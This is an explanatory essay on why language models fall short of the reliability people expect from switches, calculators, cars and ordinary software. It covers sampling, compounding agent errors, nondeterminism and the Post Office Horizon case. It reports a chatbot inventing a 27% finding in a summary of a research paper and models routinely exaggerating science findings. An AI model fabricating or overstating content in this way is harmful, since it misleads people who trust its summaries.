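# Language models and the reliability people expect of software

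## What is the complaint, and what does "reliable" mean?

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them on the same devices as spreadsheets and calculators, and many likewise expect any answer the computer gives to be right. Language models are often right but sometimes wrong, and they usually sound equally sure in both cases.

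Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude in April 2026 to summarise a research paper that he and Kirsten Jack had published in 2018. The summary credited the paper with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and it also got the year wrong. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and studied what the participants' poems showed about their understanding of environmental change. Their study is qualitative, has nothing to do with memory, and contains no 27% figure. Illingworth caught the invented finding only because he had co-written the paper. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

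One anecdote doesn't establish a failure rate. Illingworth reports that he now almost never gets invented references, and that most of the remaining errors are overclaims, such as a summary that presents a correlation in the paper as a cause. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports the same tendency across almost 5,000 summaries, though the models that wrote them are now old.

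The complaint is that language models are unreliable in ways people wouldn't accept from other tools. Nobody would keep a light switch that sometimes turned on the radio, a calculator that occasionally made up a digit, or a car that behaved like this. Product Picnic's *AI can make mistakes* goes further, arguing that ordinary software with a language model's reliability would be illegal by now. *LLMs are a 400-year-long confidence trick* traces the expectation that machines will be reliable to the mechanical calculators of Schickard and Pascal. Since then, people have learned to redo their own calculations when their answer differs from the machine's.

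Others think the expectation should change. *AI is fickle and fallible. Here's why that's confounding your expectations* recommends treating a chatbot as a gifted colleague whose work needs checking. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2024 that people tolerate error in weather forecasting but expect the same kind of technology to behave like software when it is part of a consumer product. The online commenter potatolicious (2025) points out that process engineers have always had to design production lines around human error rates. Much of this argument uses the word "reliable" for several different properties without distinguishing them.

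### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next, until it draws a token that marks the end. The usual way of turning scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which gives a token with score *z*ᵢ the probability

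e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the "temperature", which sets how random the draw is. If three candidate tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at *T* = 1; at *T* = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 87%. An exponential is never zero, so softmax never completely rules out any continuation, as Computational Complexity's *Because It Doesn't Have To* (2026) notes. Chatbots do not normally show users the temperature setting, and *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?* objects that a single random draw therefore looks like the product's authoritative answer.

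No step in this loop checks the sentence against the facts. Training makes true continuations more likely in many contexts, but after "poetry boosts memory by", the model will produce some number, whether or not it is correct.

A calculator runs on rules that somebody wrote. It converts the keys 2, + and 2 into binary numbers and applies a fixed method for addition, as the newsletter Normcore Tech explains. A programmer can read every step, and if the answer is wrong, some step is wrong. Conjuring Code's *Gears and Ghosts* compares such software to a gear whose teeth always mesh the same way. It calls language models guessing machines, which keep guessing even where they have no way to guess correctly.

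Guessing lets models do tasks that nobody has written rules for, such as summarising an arbitrary research paper. Computational Complexity argues that machine learning works so well because a model can assign probability to several answers, which lets it take on problems too complicated to solve outright. The same freedom lets a model put a wrong figure, such as the 27%, in a summary.

### The terms, and how they come apart

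| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement of correct behaviour that a result either meets or does not | The timetable gives 8:15, so a train that leaves at 8:20 is late |
| Correctness | Agreement between a result and its specification | The till gives the right change |
| Reliability | The probability that a system does what it should, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions | A car starts on 998 of 1,000 winter mornings |
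| Determinism | The same output whenever the input is the same, whether or not that output is correct | Button B4 always drops the same chocolate bar, whatever the label promises |
| Consistency | How far repeated attempts at the same task succeed or fail alike | A worn key that opens the door on some tries only has little of it |
| Availability | The share of time during which people can use a service, whatever the quality of its answers | A helpline picks up day and night, even if the advice is poor |
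| Silent failure | A failure that gives the user no sign that anything went wrong | A smoke alarm has a dead battery and no warning light |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual success | A friend who is "80% sure" turns out right four times in five |

Some engineering literature uses "silent failure" differently from the table. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses it for a system that delivers nothing at all, and uses "unsignaled failure" for a wrong result that arrives without a warning. The table uses "silent failure" in the second sense, which is the one that fits Illingworth's summary. Conventional software can also fail this way. *In defence of correctness* (2026) describes a system that calculated wrong numbers without crashing or raising an error.

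The same essay reports an objection from the programmer Dan North that people who commission software often do not know what they want, and then nobody can define "correct". This problem is much larger for chatbots because people use them for nearly anything. Illingworth's request was one of the easy cases because the paper itself served as the specification, but a request for "a good birthday speech" has no such specification.

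Determinism does not make a system correct. A stopped clock gives the same output every time anyone looks and is always available, but it shows the right time for only two of the 1,440 minutes in a day. It also fails silently, since its hands look just like those of a working clock. Galois' *Broken Clocks and Generative Models* adds that a stopped clock still works as a paperweight, so whether it is "broken" depends on what it is used for. Removing the randomness from a language model would not make its answers more correct either. If 27 was the most likely continuation, Illingworth would have got 27 every time he asked.

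Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them. Her calibration is perfect, but anyone who took each forecast as a promise carried an umbrella unnecessarily on 30 days. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who quotes the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both calibration and what it calls discrimination. To measure calibration, it groups a system's answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. To measure discrimination, it takes every pair of one success and one failure and counts how often the success had the higher confidence.

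The mathematician Terence Tao singled out this property in an interview in February 2026. In the passage that Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026) reproduces, Tao accepts tentative proposals from an AI tool as long as it flags the uncertainty, but he objects that the tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately". Accurate confidence ratings are a milder demand than the calculator's standard, and a model could meet it while still making many mistakes.

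Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Suppose two systems each succeed in half of all attempts. One always completes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every attempt at every task. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes by taking the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second scores 0. A user can learn which tasks the first system can do and give it only those. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude more generally, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, and that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence from within that range.

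### The arithmetic of repeated use

Advanced Web's *Thoughts on unreliable computing* calls anything that works 99% of the time unreliable, though 99% would be a high score on an exam. It gives the example of a phone whose alarm once failed to go off, after which its owner still slept badly before important mornings. A daily alarm that works 99% of the time fails three or four times a year.

People use software far more often than that. Ten uses a day make 3,650 a year. The table gives the average number of failures at different success rates, and its last column is for a single 100-step task in which every step has to succeed.

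| Success rate per use or step | Failures at 10 uses a day | 100-step tasks that finish correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 365 a year | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | about 37 a year | about 37% |
| 99.9% | about 4 a year | about 90% |
| 99.99% | about 1 every three years | about 99% |

(That 37 turns up twice in one row is a coincidence.)

The count doesn't measure how bad each failure is, though a deleted file is worse than a clumsy sentence. It also leaves out whether the user notices. If all 37 failures came with an error message, the user would have to try again 37 times. If they are silent, the user either accepts 37 wrong results somewhere among 3,650 or checks everything. Illingworth puts the time to open a source and check one figure at about two minutes. At that rate, checking all 3,650 results takes about 120 hours a year.

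Reliability gets worse when a task has steps that depend on one another. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser or a database, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each of *N* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and no errors are corrected, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*N*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of completing the task drops below one half at 69 steps.

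The formula is more encouraging when solved for the number of steps. A model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, or about 34 at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that gains in accuracy that look tiny on short questions can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

The assumptions that errors are independent and that they are never repaired are both false for real agents, and they mislead in opposite directions. Repair helps a great deal. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of permanently ruining the run. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, about six in ten survive.

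Errors that cause further errors have the opposite effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 runs and concludes that reliability decays faster than it would if errors were independent. One of the models, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33.0%. The paper's averages across all ten models make its conclusion hard to accept as a general rule, because success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the roughly 34% that the formula predicts.

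*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues for a slower decline, at least in long texts, because only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and the risk of error is concentrated in a few decisions. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors only as a useful baseline and suggests that long runs tend either to succeed or to fail badly. That seems about right on this evidence. The 37% figure is a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it is a reason to ask how an agent detects and repairs its errors.

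### Two questions about expectation

Whether 37 failures a year is too many depends on what the user could fairly count on. The complaint mixes this question with a factual one, which is what people do expect of language models. Researchers can survey people about their expectations and observe whether they check the answers, with or without the small grey line under the chat box that reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

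What people are justified in expecting is harder to determine, and no survey can settle it. It depends on how often the models fail at a given task, what their makers promise, what the law requires, and how much harm an error does. An expectation can be unjustified even if nearly everyone holds it. It can also be too low, since users who have grown used to mistakes may put up with a product that ought to be better. Avižienis and colleagues defined a dependable system as one that delivers "service that can justifiably be trusted". They also offered a definition that engineers can test, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, though someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

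## How reliable are light switches, calculators, cars and ordinary software?

Standards committees have decided part of what is acceptable for a household light switch. European switches fall under EN 60669-1, an adapted version of the international standard IEC 60669-1. It covers manually operated switches for alternating current in homes and similar buildings, up to 440 volts and 63 amps (SIST, 2018). In the endurance test, a machine flips sample switches on and off under electrical load. An ordinary 10-amp switch has to survive 40,000 operations, which would take about eleven years at ten operations a day. The American standard, UL 20, requires 30,000.

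A light switch's reliability also depends on the kind of load it controls. IEC (2017), the international standards body, added a test for lamps with built-in electronics, which can draw a surge of current when switched on.

Passing the test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose three samples each survive 40,000 operations, for a total of 120,000 without a failure. If the chance of failure is constant, we can estimate the limit with a standard statistical rule, which divides 3 by the number of trials. This gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 40,000 operations. For a switch used ten times a day, that limit allows about one failure every eleven years. Real switches are probably more reliable than that, but passing the test doesn't by itself prove it.

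A switch also needs electricity. US customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and hurricanes accounted for 80% of that time (Utility Dive, 2025). Major events usually explain the differences between years, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Without them, the average is about two hours a year. Power is therefore available 99.98% of the time in a calm year, compared with 99.87% in 2024. In Puerto Rico, customers lost power for about 27 hours a year between 2021 and 2024, even without counting hurricanes (EIA, *Even without hurricanes, customers in Puerto Rico lose about 27 hours*, 2025). The duration of outages there not caused by major events rose 19% in 2025 (EIA, *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events*, 2026).

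So light switches do sometimes fail to turn on the light. When they do, the room stays dark, and everybody in it knows.

### Calculators and the Pentium bug

A ten-digit calculator shows 1 ÷ 3 as 0.3333333333. Typing that number back in and multiplying it by 3 gives 0.9999999999. The difference from 1 is rounding error, which occurs in every machine that stores numbers in a fixed number of digits. Most computers follow a standard called IEEE 754, whose common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. A single addition or division is rounded to the nearest number the format can hold, so within the format's normal range the result is off by at most one part in 2⁵³, or about one in nine quadrillion.

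That limit covers a single operation, and small errors can add up. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) describes a lethal case. The Patriot system counted time in tenths of a second, and its 24-bit arithmetic cut about 0.000000095 seconds off each tenth. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, long enough for an incoming Scud missile to travel more than half a kilometre. In February 1991, the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Even so, an engineer could have calculated the drift in advance by hand.

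The Pentium bug was a different kind of error. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) and got inconsistent results. He traced the problem to the division circuit of Intel's new Pentium processor. The chip divides in steps, somewhat like long division on paper, and at each step it looks up the next digit of the answer in a table. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Intel blamed a faulty script for omitting them. Ken Shirriff, who examined the chip's circuitry under a microscope in 2024, found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and attributes the omissions to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

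Most divisions never used the bad entries. Those that did could go wrong as early as the fourth significant digit, a much larger error than rounding would cause. The best-known example is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which equals about 1.33382. Every flawed Pentium gave 1.33374 every time, with no warning.

Intel estimated that the error would affect one in nine billion random divisions, and that an average spreadsheet user would meet it once in 27,000 years. IBM's estimate was once in 24 days. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, mostly because the companies assumed different amounts of use. Intel assumed roughly 1,000 divisions a day, whereas IBM assumed more than four million for someone recalculating large spreadsheets. IBM also argued that the numbers in real spreadsheets hit the bad entries far more often than random ones, about once in 100 million divisions. IBM had a stake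 in the dispute because it was developing a rival processor, the PowerPC. A failure rate depends heavily on how people use the machine, which is why the definition of reliability includes "under stated conditions".

Intel had found the flaw months before it became public and had planned to correct it quietly in later chips. At first it offered replacements only to customers who could show that their work needed the accuracy. The press reported the flaw, jokes about Pentium arithmetic spread online, and on 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. Eight days later Intel apologised and offered a free replacement to any owner who asked. It set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

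People had lived with rounding for decades, so they seem to have expected something narrower than perfect arithmetic. They expected errors to stay within a published limit, and a manufacturer that knew of a worse one to tell its customers. Intel's statistical defence may well have been right for most people who used a Pentium at home, but it didn't help them, because no owner could tell whether a particular result was one of the bad ones. No language model comes near an error rate as low as one in nine billion answers, so the same defence would be much weaker for a seller of language models.

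Processors still miscalculate. In *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of the independent calculating units on a chip. One defective core made an error in encryption that it exactly reversed in decryption, so files it encrypted were readable on that core but gibberish on any other. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Shaobu Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and reported in 2023 that 3.61 per 10,000 were faulty.

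These faults are often intermittent and may depend on temperature or on the data, which makes them harder to catch than the Pentium's fault. People therefore trust computer arithmetic a little too much. This is harmless for most purposes, and the companies that found the defects ran enough machines to encounter rare faults every day.

### Cars

"The car works" can mean that it starts, that it has no dangerous defect, or that nobody crashes it. Drivers most notice whether it starts. The German motoring club ADAC attended about 3.6 million breakdowns in 2024, and weak or faulty batteries caused about 45% of them. A flat battery is inconvenient, but the driver notices it right away.

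Defects in cars can stay hidden for years. In Great Britain more than a quarter of cars fail their annual roadworthiness test at the first attempt, often because of lamps, tyres or brakes that the owner had been driving with. American manufacturers and importers issued more than 1,000 safety recalls in 2024. The largest recall in US history covered some 67 million airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata. Inflators operate only in a crash, and some of Takata's then exploded and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers.

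A car is far more reliable than the system of car, driver and road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated about 39,000 road deaths for 2024, or 1.2 per 100 million miles. Police reported about 6.1 million crashes in 2023, roughly one for every half-million miles. In an NHTSA survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, investigators assigned the "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events, to the driver in 94% of cases and to the vehicle in 2%. The agency warned against treating the critical reason as the whole cause, since a badly designed junction can contribute to a driver's mistake.

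Society tolerates the remaining crashes, but with conditions. Drivers need a licence, many countries require regular inspections, and almost everywhere owners must carry insurance so that crash victims get compensation. These rules took decades to build, and people may not accept crashes by self-driving cars on the same terms. People who complain about language models compare them with a car that starts every morning, but cars look less reliable when they are judged by what happens in traffic.

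### Ordinary software

Software licences guarantee little. The MIT License, one of the most widely used open-source licences, provides software "as is", without warranty of any kind. In its Windows licence, Microsoft promises that the software will perform "substantially as described" and limits most claims to a refund, though consumer and product liability law may give buyers further rights. Buyers rarely read these terms and base their expectations on daily use, in which a spreadsheet adds a column correctly thousands of times in a row.

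When ordinary software does fail, it can fail on a large scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Its own investigation found that one part of the program expected 21 inputs and another supplied only 20. Testers had missed the mismatch because all their test cases allowed any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The 19 July update was the first to require a specific value there, and the computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing input.

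In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas explained why testing misses such faults. An engineer who loads a bridge with 10 tonnes and then with 20 can be fairly confident about 15, because the physical quantities change smoothly. A program moves between discrete states, and one changed bit can send it down a path that no test has taken. Digital hardware shares the problem, but much of it consists of many copies of the same small circuit, which engineers can test thoroughly. Large programs have far more states and much less repetition.

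Testing every possible input is impractical. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Parnas's argument rules out inferring that a program is right in one case because it was right in a nearby one, but it doesn't rule out estimating a failure rate. If testers draw inputs at random from the way people use the program, 30,000 successes in a row support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, whether or not the program is discrete. Parnas and two colleagues worked out such tests for nuclear plant software in 1990. The estimate holds only while usage stays the same, so it would no longer have applied to CrowdStrike's software once its usage changed on the morning of 19 July.

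Software is also less repeatable than people think. Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem examined 132 software faults in a printing program for *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). All but one went away when the program tried again, because they depended on timing or some other temporary condition, which is why restarting a faulty program is sound advice.

Large online services set explicit reliability targets, an approach Google calls site reliability engineering. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Beyer, Jones and colleagues, calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Each extra nine in the availability figure costs more, and users soon stop noticing the improvement because their own wifi and electricity fail more often than the service does. A service that is available 99.99%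 of the time is down for 53 minutes a year, while the average American's power was out for 660 minutes in 2024.

The gap between the target and 100% is called the "error budget". At 99.9%, a service can be down for about 43 minutes every 30 days, or fail one request in a thousand. While some of the budget is left, developers can risk releasing new features. Once it is used up, releases stop until the service recovers. Developers and operators agree on this rule in advance so that they don't have to argue after every outage.

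It works because ordinary software is fairly easy to check and repair. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy, who also co-edited the Google book, and Underwood explain that operators send the service a request whose correct response they know, set an alarm for when it misses its target, and release each new version gradually while monitoring it. If something breaks, they build a corrected version and can strongly presume that it will fix the fault. The paper calls conventional systems "(ostensibly) deterministic", and the qualifier is warranted because they don't always behave predictably. The budget also counts only failures that the monitoring can detect, so a service that promptly returned a wrong balance every time could have perfect availability.

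### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office had such a system in Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu that reached its branches around 1999 and began to show shortfalls of cash that did not exist. In one case in 2015, the screen froze while a subpostmaster, one of the self-employed people who run most branches, was recording a transfer of £8,000. She pressed enter several times, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and her accounts came out £24,000 short. Many subpostmasters paid for shortfalls out of their own savings because their contracts made them liable, and the Post Office prosecuted others.

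Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon software, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The yearly rate rose roughly sevenfold, with no obvious sign that subpostmasters had become more dishonest. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions on 24 May 2024.

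A change in the law had made those convictions easier to obtain. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this requirement removed because it worried that cases would fail on technicalities. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. A common law presumption then applied that the computer was operating correctly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

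Courts had developed the presumption for mechanical instruments such as speedometers and traffic lights. It is reasonable for these because a speedometer that reads correctly at 30 and 50 miles an hour is probably right at 40. Parnas argues that this inference isn't justified for software. Horizon could balance the books correctly in thousands of branches and, on the same day, record a false debt in another.

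The presumption made it hard for subpostmasters to defend themselves, because they had to show that Horizon was faulty when the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence. In a statement reproduced by BCS, the British professional body for computing, the ministry instead blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which it said a different presumption would not have prevented. This is partly right, because the Post Office did withhold what it knew about bugs. Lawyers and computer scientists had already sent the ministry proposals for reform at its request, and IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) treats disclosure as central to the right to a fair trial.

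Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and almost a year later the opposition's spokesman in the House of Lords was still asking for the result, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*. By then the campaign group JUSTICE had briefed Parliament in favour of admissibility requirements, and its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) says AI and deepfakes make them more urgent. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, told the House that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their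 criminal courts still function.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister chose to use the rules of criminal procedure instead. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. That worry is fair, since almost every prosecution includes a phone record or a timestamp, but Chakrabarti's text would have allowed unchallenged evidence without that proof.

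The draft has a narrower purpose than her amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists it under hearsay evidence and describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions that the law already sets. It had not taken effect by the autumn. The next amendments, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October 2026 but did not change the hearsay rules, and the presumption still applies.

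The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that it distributed on floppy disks. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe. Baroness Kidron raised the newer problem of hallucinations in the March debate. In the passage that Parallel Parliament reproduces, she argued that if courts keep presuming that information from a computer is reliable when hallucinations are common, the presumption is untrue and breeds distrust in the law.

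### The four compared

None of the four machines is perfectly reliable. The table uses the figures above, which measure different things, so the rows are not a ranking.

| | How often it fails | Does the failure show? | Does it repeat? | Who puts it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | Samples must survive 40,000 operations; US power was out for about 11 hours per customer in 2024 | Yes, the room stays dark | A broken switch keeps failing; a power cut ends | An electrician or the power company |
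| Calculator or processor | Rounding is constant but limited; about 4 in 10,000 processors at Alibaba were faulty | Rounding is predictable; a miscalculation is usually silent | Rounding and design flaws repeat exactly; a defective core may err only sometimes | The manufacturer, or an operator who removes the chip |
| Car | About one reported crash per half-million miles, mostly involving driver error | Breakdowns and crashes do; some defects stay hidden until a crash | A defect remains until repair; a crash is a single event | A garage or the manufacturer; insurance pays for much of the damage |
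| Ordinary software | No general rate; a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days | A crash does; a wrong balance may not | Often, though some faults vanish on a second try | The supplier, with an update, once it accepts that there is a fault |

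## How do language model errors differ from software bugs and human mistakes?

CrowdStrike's engineers could repair their faulty update because the fault was in a specific place in the program. The crash was clearly a failure, and anyone could reproduce it by running the update. The engineers could trace it to a mismatch between two parts of the program, correct the mismatch, and add a test to keep it from recurring.

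The 27% that Claude invented for Illingworth's paper is harder to reproduce and trace than most software bugs. If Illingworth had asked again, he might have got a different figure or an accurate summary. Tracing the error is harder still. The engineers who run a model can inspect every multiplication it performs, but the multiplications use billions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of these is labelled with what it does. Researchers can link some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but they have no routine way to trace a wrong answer to the training text responsible for it.

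Developers try to fix a language model's errors by training it further, changing the training data or adding a written instruction, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Each of these changes affects many answers at once and may make some of them worse.

Checking that a repair worked also takes more effort. A regression test repeats a case that once failed, and for most conventional bugs a single run is enough. If a model still makes the old mistake on 1% of runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Those runs cover only one wording of the question.

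Somebody also has to grade the answers to requests that have no specification, such as the birthday speech. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that human graders can disagree, and that models used as graders can give higher scores to longer answers or to their own. A change of grader can therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

Ordinary software can behave differently from one run to the next, and fixed bugs can return. Explanations of AI for newcomers often deny both, which exaggerates the contrast with language models. Suppose two people each withdraw £60 at the same moment from a joint account that holds £100. If the bank's program reads the balance for both of them before it subtracts either sum, both withdrawals go through. If one request arrives a moment later, the program refuses it. Such faults have many opportunities to occur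 in programs that do several things at once or run on several machines, and Gray's printing program at Tandem showed how readily they disappear on a second try. A fixed bug can return when, for instance, a programmer accidentally overwrites the fix.

So the difference in reproducibility is a matter of degree. The difference in repair seems larger to me than to most defenders of the models, or at least harder to engineer away. A programmer who finds the banking fault can prevent it for every customer by locking the account during each withdrawal.

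### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the program draws each token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-service agent with four possible responses to a refund request. It has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of passing the case to a person, a 14.2% chance of asking for clarification and a 1.9% chance of refusing. The program divides the line from 0 to 1 into four stretches of those lengths, generates a random number, and takes the step whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.50, it looks up the order; if the number is 0.99, it refuses the refund. If many customers sent the same message, about one in fifty would be refused.

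Those figures are for a temperature of 1. The scores stay the same at other temperatures, but the chance of a refusal falls to about 0.1% at 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at 2.

Even this randomness is repeatable in principle. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same "seed". Anyone who controls the seed, the model, the input and the hardware can reproduce the same draw.

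Setting the temperature to zero should remove the random draw of each token. The formula divides by the temperature, so software treats zero as a special case and normally picks the highest-scoring token every time. In practice, the answers still vary, partly because of rounding.

Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010, so the order of the additions changes the answer. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model needs a huge number of additions for every token.

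The order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on other users' requests. Servers process many requests together in batches to use the chips much more efficiently. With a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. Another user's request arriving at the same time can therefore change the last digits of a score. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks and therefore the text it continues from.

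*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified batching as the main cause of the nondeterminism. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. This was evidence against a common explanation, that results vary because the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order.

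The lab then asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so the experiment measured variation and not error.

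To fix this, the lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that they always add each request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one part. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) shows that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, had built on the fix before the end of the month.

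More than a year later, the standard way of batching still causes the problem. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept one request the same and changed the others in its batch. Pairs of runs produced the same text only 52.59% of the time. In a smaller study of 188 requests that called for an action by another program, two of the actions changed (about 1%). But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a day.

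Their own fix keeps the shape of the batch constant and adds less than 1% to the running time of one standard system. They also found that, on one type of chip, the same prompt could produce different texts even when it ran alone, until they switched off a default component. This qualifies Thinking Machines Lab's claim that repeating the same batch gives identical calculations.

Ordinary users can't apply any of these fixes to a hosted chatbot. Some can't even set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards ignore the temperature setting.

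### Repeating a mistake, and rewording a question

Removing this variation doesn't remove the errors. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* argues that repetition might even make an error such as the 27% more convincing, since a user who gets a different figure each time has reason to be suspicious. That is plausible, though repeatability also helps engineers investigate the error.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still change its answer when the user changes a few words. A bank's online form turns a transfer into fixed fields, such as an amount and an account number, before the program processes it. A language model instead receives the user's exact words as tokens, and any of them can affect the scores. "When is the deadline?" and "What's the deadline?" are therefore different inputs. Training tends to make the answers similar but doesn't guarantee that they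 match.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) shows that a model can be stable when the same prompt is repeated but unstable when the prompt changes slightly. The researchers gave models the same genetic data and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. Some models returned almost the same list every time they got the same prompt, but a prompt with a slightly different emphasis could produce a list with very little overlap. Part of that change may have been a reasonable response to the different instruction.

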